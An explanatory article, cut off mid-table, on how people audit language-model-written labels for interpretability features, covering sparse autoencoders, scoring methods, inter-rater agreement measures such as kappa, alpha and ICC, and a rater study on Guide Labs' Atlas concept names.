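# Human audits of model-generated explanation concepts: rater agreement and LLM judges as substitutes

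## What are model-generated explanation concepts, and why ask people to check them?

Model-generated explanation concepts are short plain-language descriptions, such as "names of capital cities" or "typing errors", that a language model writes to explain what some part of another model computes. They come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers therefore split these lists into parts, find the texts that activate each part, and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. One run can produce tens of thousands of descriptions, far more than anyone will read, so in a human audit people check a sample under a fixed protocol.

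### Features, sparse autoencoders and concept layers

Naming single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer, works badly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that one neuron often activates on a mix of unrelated inputs because a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them.

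Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector as *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, so typically fewer than 1% of the entries are non-zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation. Training does not label the features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which 3,584 numbers at one layer of the open model Gemma-2-9b become 16,384 features; other SAEs have up to 262,144.

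Some developers build named concepts into the model from the start. A concept bottleneck model sends every input through a layer whose units each stand for a named concept, then computes its answer from that layer. The original design computed the answer as a weighted sum and relied on people to supply the concept annotations, which is expensive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a successor for text classification in which GPT-4 supplies the annotations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put a concept layer into a general language model, Steerling-8B. The concept names come from Atlas, an automatically built library of over 33,000 concepts. They define a concept as a variable the model computes with, paired with a description for the human reader. This definition fits SAE features equally well, and in both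 cases it is an open question whether the description fits the variable.

### How a pipeline labels a feature

Suppose an SAE feature activates on words like "regret" and "unable to offer" where a letter politely turns somebody down. This hypothetical example follows the usual steps.

To gather evidence about a feature, the pipeline first runs a large body of text through the model, records the feature's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and keeps the excerpts with the highest values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and keeps the top 20 fragments. For the invented feature, the excerpts would be rejections from universities, employers and insurers.

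Next, a language model writes the label. In that protocol, GPT-4 receives five of the 20 fragments with their activations and suggests when the feature fires. Suppose it answers "formal business correspondence". The label reads well and fits every excerpt, but it is wrong because the feature stays at zero on an invoice or a letter of acceptance.

A second model then scores the label in one of several ways. In simulation scoring, the scorer uses the label to predict the activation of every token in new text fragments, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI described two tests that take less compute. In detection, the scorer uses the label to identify which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

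Almost everybody works this way because it is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling and scoring 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

### How a wrong label passes

Detection scoring often uses 50 activating excerpts and 50 random ones. Suppose the scorer is given the label "formal business correspondence" and marks 48 of the 50 rejection letters as matches. Formal letters are rare in web text, so it marks perhaps one of the 50 random excerpts. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two success rates, is then (0.96 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.97, which looks excellent. If we keep the same label but replace the random excerpts with 50 formal letters that turn nobody down, and the scorer marks 47 of them as matches, balanced accuracy drops to (0.96 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.51, about chance.

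Fuzzing would probably not catch the error either, because "regret" looks more like business correspondence than a randomly marked "Tuesday" does. EleutherAI noted in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and that simulation scoring tends to have the same weakness. Their example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" matches every text that activates the feature, but also many that don't.

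Pipelines have improved since. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two different models each write labels and test the other's. The test set includes harder negatives, which are excerpts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. These would expose the invented label only if the SAE has a neighbouring feature for other formal letters. The two models may also miss the same errors.

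Test items can reveal the correct answer even without the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of the small model GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features with their labels and scores. The activating examples were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, so the peak nearly always fell on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLM scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 under a more cautious assumption about their placement. Chen found no signs that the LLM scorers used this shortcut, but only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it.

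Even so, the scores can depend on the labels. On windows cut without the giveaway, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the true activations when it had the real labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. High scores can also be rare. Feldhus and Kopf note that in the 2023 work that introduced simulation scoring, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. But a high score is evidence for a label only if a rule that ignores the label does worse on the same items, and few pipelines report that comparison.

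Human checks do find bad labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a hand check of 100 descriptions that an LLM judge had scored zero. The check traced 43.5% of these failures to poor automatic labels in the reference data and 11% to errors by the judge; only about 27% were plain mistakes by the model under test. Because the check covered only failures, these shares don't measure how common bad labels are overall. They do show that the labeller and the judge both made errors, which the automatic score could not separate. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement "self-referential" because language models both write and evaluate the explanations, with no external ground truth.

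People may come to rely on model-generated descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a detector that explains each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their automatically generated descriptions. A writer who wants to contest a verdict would have to respond to those descriptions.

### Four claims an audit might test

"The label is right" can mean at least four things, and the invented feature comes out differently on each.

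| Claim | The invented feature | What it takes to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence has a recognisable common theme | True: every excerpt is a polite refusal | The excerpts |
| The label names that theme | False: "formal business correspondence" is too broad | The excerpts and the label |
| The label predicts when the feature activates | False: the feature is silent on invoices | Fresh excerpts and the recorded activations |
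| The concept plays the claimed role in the model's computation | Unknown | An experiment on the model |

Human raters can judge the theme and the naming by reading, but their judgements cover only the evidence they are shown. EleutherAI found that labels written from the top activating excerpts alone were too narrow and did worse across the feature's whole range. Raters who see only those excerpts could therefore unanimously approve a label that fails on weaker activations.

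When a label is tested by prediction, a human rater takes the scorer's place and judges whether new excerpts fit the label. Only the activation record shows whether the feature fired on those excerpts. If the rater's judgments don't match the record, the cause may be a bad label or a careless rater.

Raters cannot determine a feature's role in the model's computation from texts alone. One feature in EleutherAI's post activated on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but it made words like "she" and "her" more likely as the next token. A rater who saw only the activating texts would correctly report no theme and would learn nothing about what the feature does. Once someone has run an experiment to test the feature's effect, raters can judge whether the model's output changed in the way the label implies.

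Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built an automatic evaluation that keeps several of these questions apart. It has four scores:

- clarity: whether texts written from the label activate the feature;
- responsiveness: whether natural texts that express the concept activate it more strongly than others;
- purity: whether strong activations occur only on the concept;
- faithfulness: whether changing the activation makes the model produce more of the concept.

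One feature activated on the expression "under someone's belt", and its label was "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the real texts contained the word "belt", but new sentences written from the label failed to activate the feature. On 1,000 features drawn at random from an SAE with about 16,000, the labels that Puri and colleagues generated with their own pipeline averaged 0.78 on responsiveness and 0.17 on faithfulness. The gap overstates the problem somewhat, because the two scores use different scales and the faithfulness score misses features that suppress a concept. It is still wide enough that a label's good fit to the inputs should not count as evidence about the feature's role in the model.

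In a model with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, each concept's contribution to the output is exact by construction, so the variable certainly takes part in the computation. Its description can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender, which makes the label misleading. They criticize SAEs more strongly because SAE features have no built-in tie to the prediction and, according to work they cite, differ from one training run to the next. Although they are promoting an alternative, their objection doesn't depend on that alternative, and human approval of an SAE label doesn't answer it.

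### How rarely explainability papers test on people

The best-known count comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. Three people scored each of the 253. They set 16 aside as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found some in 128, or 0.7% of the total. The laboratory's news page gives 126 instead of 128, which is also 0.7%.

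The 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Nobody opened the 18,001 papers whose abstracts lacked a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The search terms did not include the word "study", so "user study" alone would not have qualified a paper. Another review, *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyses 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, which makes 128 look low. 607 would be about 3% of the 18,254 papers, though the two reviews draw on different collections. Human testing still seems uncommon under any plausible correction. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7%.

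Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable. The review of 607 papers found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations.

Neither review is specifically about feature labels. The Scopus search required words like "explainable" or "interpretable" right next to "AI" or "machine learning", so it probably missed much of the work on SAEs. The closest thing to a count for that literature is the survey by Feldhus and Kopf, who judge human evaluation to be less common there than in related areas of language research. They attribute this to the cost and ambiguity of saying what a mixed unit "does", and to a tradition of writing explanations for experts who debug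 models. SAE researchers do inspect features by hand, but according to Kim and colleagues they usually sample around a hundred, or about 0.6% of the labels for an SAE with 16,384 features.

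## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the share of items on which they gave the same answer. It is misleading when nearly every correct answer is "no", as happens with features that rarely activate. Other measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, with versions for ordered scales, larger groups of raters and incomplete data. All of these measures use the answers raters gave before any discussion, because raters who settle their differences first will always agree.

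### Two raters, yes or no

Raw agreement, *P*<sub>o</sub>, is the number of matching answers divided by the number of items. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement the two raters would be expected to reach if each kept their own rate of "yes" and "no" but answered at random. For each category *c*, the share of items the first rater put there is multiplied by the share the second rater put there, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the sum of these products: *P*<sub>e</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>1c</sub>*p*<sub>2c</sub>. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

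Suppose two raters read 100 texts and mark whether each one expresses a concept. The table compares a rare concept with a common one.

| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| Only the first says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

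For the rare concept, each rater marked 5 texts, so *P*<sub>e</sub> = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 and κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. The problem is also visible in the raw counts. Of the 8 texts that at least one rater marked as expressing the rare concept, both raters marked only 2, compared with 47 of 53 for the common concept.

If the second rater instead answered "no" to every text without reading it, raw agreement on the rare concept would rise from 94% to 95%, because the first rater still says yes to 5 texts. Kappa would fall to 0, because chance agreement would also be 95%.

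### Why sparse features make the choice matter

Few of an SAE's features are active at once, so a random sample of 100 inputs would contain, on average, less than one that activates a given feature. Auditors can avoid this by choosing inputs that activate the feature for half of the sample, but the resulting kappa measures agreement only on that balanced sample.

Kappa can fall sharply when a concept is rare, even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each misjudge 3% of texts, independently of each other and regardless of whether the concept is present. Their raw agreement is about 94% however common the concept is, but their kappa is 0.88 if half the texts express it, 0.59 if 5% do, and 0.23 if 1% do.

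Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both positions. Kilem Gwet finds it unacceptable that *P*<sub>e</sub> is calculated from all the ratings as if raters had assigned every one of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a population whose members are nearly all alike. The 1% case supports the reply, because only about a quarter of the texts that either rater flags express the concept. The low kappa therefore fairly reflects the quality of those flags, even if it understates the raters' general skill.

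Gwet's own measure, AC1, uses a different formula for chance agreement. With two categories, *P*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers across both raters. For the rare concept above, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93.

Papers with lopsided data often report AC1 alongside kappa. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of a pipeline for tracking AI harms and judged most of it correct. Kappa was 0.000 in subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant answer, while AC1 and raw agreement were high throughout. The paper concludes that reliability was consistently strong, which is too generous because AC1 can be high even when one rater isn't distinguishing between items at all. In the rare-concept example, the rater who says "no" to everything gets an AC1 of 0.95, slightly higher than the careful rater's 0.93.

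*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports percent agreement instead of kappa. In the study, a language model wrote short explanations for recommended hotels and coffees, which were then audited to see whether the product data supported their environmental claims. Two researchers re-labelled 59 explanations and agreed on 58 of them (98.3%). They labelled almost all of them "supported", and the paper calls kappa uninformative under such skew. Kappa would have been exactly 0 if the disputed explanation was the only one that either rater marked as anything other than "supported".

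Reporting raw agreement was reasonable here, but 98.3% is weak evidence that the raters would have recognised an unsupported claim. An LLM judge had found only six unsupported claims among 790 explanations, so a sample of 59 drawn in the same proportions would contain less than one. The same two researchers also sorted 79 explanations by persuasive technique, and the answers were spread over several categories. Raw agreement was slightly lower, at 97.5%, but kappa was 0.97, which is much better evidence that the raters could tell the categories apart.

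Kappa is also unstable for rare concepts. If both raters had answered "yes" on one of the six split texts in the first example, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52. The same change for the common concept would have raised it only from 0.88 to 0.90. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient. For rare concepts, this interval will often be wide.

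When both raters give the same single answer for every item, *P*<sub>e</sub> is 1 and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined, but some papers report it as zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) lists κ = 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed on all 14 models. Perfect agreement makes kappa either 1 or undefined, so a reader who sees a zero needs the raw counts to tell whether the raters disagreed.

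### Ordered scales, more raters and missing ratings

Many audits ask for a score, for example how well a label fits its excerpts from 1 to 5. Plain kappa counts 4 against 5 as the same failure as 1 against 5. Weighted kappa charges more for larger gaps:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*o*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*e*<sub>ij</sub>

In this formula, *o*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of items that received score *i* from the first rater and *j* from the second, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance. The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance |*i* − *j*| in the linear version and its square in the quadratic version. With quadratic weights, scores of 1 and 5 count as sixteen times as much disagreement as scores of 4 and 5. In the geospatial review, all disagreements on one dimension were a single level apart, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than plain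 kappa.

Even with weights, kappa can be low despite close agreement when most answers are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of court rulings, two raters gave identical scores for summary form in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because one score dominated. In the same study, weighted kappa for a count with well-spread values was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

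Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. If *n* raters judge each item and *n*<sub>ij</sub> of them put item *i* in category *j*, the agreement on that item is the share of rater pairs who chose the same category:

*P*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *n*<sub>ij</sub>(*n*<sub>ij</sub> − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

When three of four raters say "yes" and one says "no", three of the six pairs of raters agree, so *P*<sub>i</sub> is 0.5. The average of *P*<sub>i</sub> over all items replaces *P*<sub>o</sub> in Cohen's formula. The chance term is Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>², where *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of all ratings that fall in category *j*.

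Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used Fleiss' kappa in *What are They Thinking?* on a task close to a feature audit. Four annotators independently marked whether short texts expressed ambition (397 texts) or envy (500 texts), and kappa was 0.75 for both. The team then removed texts with too much disagreement or doubt, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. The remaining labels are probably more consistent than 0.75 suggests, but they cover only the clearer cases.

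Using more raters doesn't stop skewed ratings from lowering kappa. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item on which eight raters reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.027.

Krippendorff's alpha covers the widest range of designs. It counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average distance between ratings of the same item. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average distance between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For yes-or-no answers the distance is 0 or 1; for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. The calculation can handle missing ratings, since an item rated by only two of five raters still supplies a pair to compare. It leaves out only items with a single rating.

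For two raters, unordered categories and complete data, alpha is very close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools the two raters' answers and includes a small-sample correction. For the rare concept above, alpha is 0.372 and kappa 0.368. James describes the two as mathematically equivalent in this case. The choice of distance changes the value much more than the choice between alpha and kappa, so an alpha for a 1-to-5 scale means little unless the distance is reported with it. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted, alpha-like coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but warn that the values are even harder to interpret.

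For numerical scores there is also the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is common in medicine and psychology. It treats the spread of scores as the sum of real differences between items, differences in the raters' general level, and random error:

ICC = σ²<sub>items</sub> / (σ²<sub>items</sub> + σ²<sub>raters</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>)

This is the absolute-agreement version for a single rater. The consistency version omits σ²<sub>raters</sub>, so a rater who always scores one point lower than the others does not lower the ICC. If an audit uses the average of *k* raters' scores, the rater and error terms are divided by *k* and the ICC rises.

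Averaging scores over several observers can raise the ICC considerably. *A Reliable Method to Assess Keel Bone Fractures in Laying Hens* reports an ICC of 0.985 for X-ray scores averaged over 14 observers. By the same formula, the ICC for one observer would be about 0.82. Both numbers are correct, but only the single-observer ICC applies to a study in which one person scores each item.

The table follows James's guide, apart from the notes on Fleiss' kappa and the ICC.

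| Measure | Raters | Answers | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Pairs | Categories | Skips incomplete pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Yes/no or unordered categories | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scale | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more (also works for two) | Yes/no or unordered categories | No: every item needs the same number of ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any, with a suitable distance | Yes |
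| ICC | Two or more | Numerical scores | Yes, with a suitable statistical model |

### What counts as good agreement?

Most papers describe their coefficient with a word from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) gives the scale as no agreement for values up to 0, none to slight for 0.01 to 0.20, fair for 0.21 to 0.40, moderate for 0.41 to 0.60, substantial for 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect for anything higher. Abdelwahab and colleagues use the scale to call their 0.75 "substantial".

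Other scales would label the same agreement differently. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents the Landis and Koch bands alongside McHugh's stricter ones, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data only at 0.80 or above and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. In Cicchetti's bands for the ICC, which the hen study uses, anything above 0.75 is "excellent".

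These boundaries are conventions, and James notes that not all researchers accept them. They also stay the same however common the concept is. The two raters with a 3% error rate would be "almost perfect" on a balanced sample, "moderate" when 5% of the texts express the concept, and "fair" at 1%. James mentions a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from repeating the annotation. For a feature audit, these adjectives would be less useful than the agreement a second group of raters reached on the same items, or a comparison of human-human with human-LLM agreement.

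### Harsh raters and demanding questions

Some studies report the correlation between two raters' scores instead of their agreement. If one rater scores four labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the first rater is always one point harsher. The consistency ICC is also 1 because it ignores this constant difference, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77 because both count it as disagreement.

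Whether the gap matters depends on how the audit uses the scores. Both raters would rank the four labels in the same order, but if the audit accepts every label with a score of at least 4, the first rater accepts one and the second accepts two. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a study of learning, argues for using correlation when the aim is only to compare groups. Its raters had kappas of 0.82 and 0.74 in two conditions, and correlations of 0.97 and 0.93. Part of that difference comes from the data compared, not from harshness. Kappa compared the marks on single answers, while the correlation compared total scores, in which individual errors partly cancel out.

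Rasch models estimate harshness directly. They come from educational testing, where an examiner's strictness should not affect a pupil's grade. The version for several raters predicts the odds that a rater chooses response *k* over the next lower response:

log(*p*<sub>k</sub> / *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − *s* − τ<sub>k</sub>

In a label audit, θ would be how well the label fits, δ how demanding the question is, *s* the rater's severity, and τ<sub>k</sub> how hard it is to move up to response *k*. "Does the label relate to these excerpts?" would have a lower δ than "Does it name exactly what they share?" If a rater with *s* = 0 has even odds of choosing the higher response, a rater with *s* = 1 chooses it about 27% of the time. The model can separate the terms only if the raters' items overlap. If one rater sees only good labels and the other only bad ones, the data can't show whether the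 first rater is more lenient or just had better labels.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this model to people and language models. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from the comment's general sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. They fitted the model to the human ratings. They then kept the resulting values for comments and questions fixed and estimated the severity of nine LLMs from the LLMs' ratings of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. In this study, a more severe rater is less likely to mark a comment as hateful.

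All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Their severity values ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A rater at −1.27 has about 3.6 times the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses as a rater at 0.

A single severity value did not fully describe the LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. Every LLM flagged comments as hate speech overall even more readily than its general severity predicted. The LLMs were generally more reluctant than predicted to flag dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both the people and the LLM raters saw a call for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the LLM raters saw a call for genocide.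 They suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally. An agreement coefficient averaged over all ten questions would have combined these opposite tendencies.

The evidence comes from one collection of mostly English comments on a single subject, with one answer per model for each comment. Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge that other uses would need their own carefully designed questions. A small feature audit could still use the basic idea, because two raters who both score all 100 labels provide enough data to estimate how much stricter one is than the other.

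### Consistent raters can be consistently wrong

Reliability is the consistency of measurements, while validity is whether they measure the right thing. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability by comparing a mercury thermometer, whose readings vary by 0.1°C, with an infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if its scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be consistently wrong, and repeating the measurement would never reveal the error.

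Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they make the same mistake. Suppose two people audit 100 labels, of which 40 are right, 30 are too broad, like "formal business correspondence" for rejection letters, and 30 are plainly wrong. Their instructions are to judge whether each label "fits" its excerpts. Both raters take this to mean that the label is true of every excerpt, but the auditors wanted to know whether it describes what distinguishes those excerpts from other text. Both therefore accept the 40 right labels and the 30 broad ones, and reject the other 30. Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but 30 of the 70 accepted labels are too broad. A third rater with the same instructions would probably accept them too.

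Raters can agree closely even when they use a scale in a faulty way. In the hate-speech study, the nine LLMs had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question, but a Rasch analysis showed that they did not use the five responses as an ordered scale, because some steps up the scale were easier to take than the steps below them. A shared tendency can also raise agreement. On the overall hate-speech question, alpha was 0.861 among the LLMs and 0.662 among the people, but every LLM leaned towards flagging if the human scale is taken as the standard.

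Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. James points out that it can reflect real ambiguity in the material instead of poor work. For example, two raters may disagree about a label because the feature activates on two unrelated themes and each rater noticed a different one. According to research James cites, however, tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement.

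James recommends reporting evidence of validity next to the coefficient, such as examples of ambiguous cases or a comparison with an outside reference. For a feature audit, the activation record can serve as that reference. The auditors could also have included a few labels they knew were too broad. Both raters would have accepted them, which would have revealed the misreading.

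## Can people name the concepts themselves, and do they accept the model's names?

People who see a fluent label next to its evidence may approve it without asking whether the evidence alone would have suggested it. To avoid this, an audit can have people first name a concept from the evidence, then later rate the model's name among several others without knowing who wrote each one. Madsen and colleagues ran such a study at Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, on the Atlas library that supplies the model's concepts. The raters found a recognisable concept in just over half of their readings, and on average they scored the language model's names higher than names written by other people. The name scores cover only 34 concepts, and the raters judged lists of words rather than the model's activations.

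### How the Atlas concepts got their names

Guide Labs built the Atlas concept library from text, before the model that uses it existed. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each usually a few sentences long, and a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags. The team grouped the roughly 14 million distinct tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, and the same Mistral model scored from 1 to 10 how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. Guide Labs kept a cluster only if it scored at least 9 for the tags at its centre, 8 for randomly drawn tags and 7 for those at its edge, which removed about 17,000 clusters.

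For each remaining cluster, Mistral read 50 to 100 of the tags and wrote a label of one to six words and a one-sentence description. The team then merged near-duplicates, and a language model wrote a new label and description for each merged group. The final library has 33,732 concepts, including about 126 fixed categories, such as tones of voice, that the team defined separately.

*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier post about the library, gives examples of two ways a name can go wrong. The tag "tidal-dissipation" led to a concept described as "Energy loss due to tidal forces" but labeled "Gravitational effects", which would also cover orbits and falling objects. A passage about two gods who compete for a goddess received the tag "goddess-suitors", which led to the concept "Divine Feminine Figures". That label may suit its cluster well, but it doesn't suit the passage. People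 who rate names can in principle catch the first problem, but they would miss the second because it lies in the link between the concept and the text.

### What the raters saw

The raters saw neither the tags nor the source texts. For each concept they had a list of "lifted words", which are words that occur much more often in text carrying the concept than in text generally. The lift of a word *w* for a concept *c* is

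lift(*w*, *c*) = *P*(*w* | *c*) / *P*(*w*)

where *P*(*w* | *c*) is how common the word is in chunks with the concept, and *P*(*w*) is how common it is across all chunks. A lift of 1 means the word is no more common than usual. The table uses invented counts for "Gravitational effects", on the assumption that 1,000 chunks out of a million carry the concept.

| Word | Concept's chunks containing it | All chunks containing it | Lift |
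|---|---|---|---|
| tidal | 400 | 2,000 | 200 |
| energy | 500 | 50,000 | 10 |
| the | 990 | 980,000 | 1.01 |
| a misspelt surname | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

"Energy" occurs in more of the concept's chunks than "tidal", but "tidal" ranks far higher because it is rare elsewhere. The misspelt surname would rank first even though it doesn't help identify the concept, so Guide Labs dropped words with too few occurrences. It also reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "tide" and "tides" count as one word.

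Such lists are quick to read, so one rater can get through many concepts. They probably work best for topics. Madsen and colleagues also count sarcasm and step-by-step reasoning as concepts, which a reader would struggle to recognise from isolated words.

### Phase 1: naming from the evidence alone

Nine people worked through the lists for 100 concepts. For each list, they wrote a name or short phrase and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. This produced 303 responses, with a median of three people per concept and a mean rating of 3.52. The raters gave a 4 or 5 in 55% of responses, a 3 in 27%, and a 1 or 2, meaning the words looked incoherent or noisy, in 17%.

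These percentages describe the sample and could differ for the whole concept library. Guide Labs had sorted its concepts by subject, using the branches of the Library of Congress Classification. It drew ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches and ten from the rest. Science makes up 38% of the library but only 10% of the sample. Estimating the percentages for the whole library would require weighting each branch by its size, but Madsen and colleagues don't report results by branch.

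The content concepts all came from clusters that passed Mistral's strict coherence filter, yet people found a clear concept in only 55% of readings. Mistral scored tags while people read lists of lifted words, so the lists may explain some of the gap. Still, a high coherence score from a language model did not guarantee that people would recognise the concept from its vocabulary.

Agreement among the raters was moderate. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.43, so differences between concepts accounted for less than half of the variation in ratings. The average of three raters would be more reliable, at about 0.69 by the usual formula. Madsen and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.65 within concepts and 1.05 overall, which would imply a correlation of 1 − 0.65²/1.05² = 0.62. This is higher than 0.43 probably because they calculated the 0.65 by dividing by the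 number of raters, which understates the spread when there are only three. Correcting for this gives about 0.43.

On the simpler question of whether a list was coherent, the raters were unanimous for 53% of concepts. If every concept had exactly three raters and each answered "coherent" at random 55% of the time, they would be unanimous for about 26%. With three raters per concept and 55% of answers "coherent", the observed 53% corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.37.

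For Phase 1, Madsen and colleagues don't report how often two people wrote equivalent names for the same list, or how often a person's name matched the Atlas label. Three people could each give a list of tidal words a 5 for coherence but name it "moons of Jupiter", "ocean tides" and "orbital physics". The coherence score would be perfect even though they had recognised three different concepts. The team still has all the names, so it could have other people judge which pairs match.

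### Phase 2: rating names without knowing who wrote them

Phase 2 comes closer to an answer, because people rated names that others had written. Eight raters scored how well each of five candidate names fitted a word list, again from 1 to 5. The five were the Atlas label, two human names from Phase 1 and two distractors, in random order. The "embedding" distractor was the label of a different concept with a similar embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The "taxonomy" distractor came from a concept nearby in the subject classification. When there was no second human name, a deliberately generic filler replaced it.

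The raters completed 205 of these five-name sets, covering 34 concepts, for 1,025 ratings in all.

| Candidate name | Ratings | Mean fit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas label | 205 | 3.98 | 1.04 |
| Human name | 402 | 3.50 | 1.17 |
| Embedding distractor | 205 | 2.72 | 1.30 |
| Taxonomy distractor | 205 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Filler | 8 | 1.62 | 1.06 |

The raters gave the Atlas labels a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for the human names. Several parts of the study design make it hard to attribute these scores only to the raters favoring fluent wording.

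| Control | What it rules out | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
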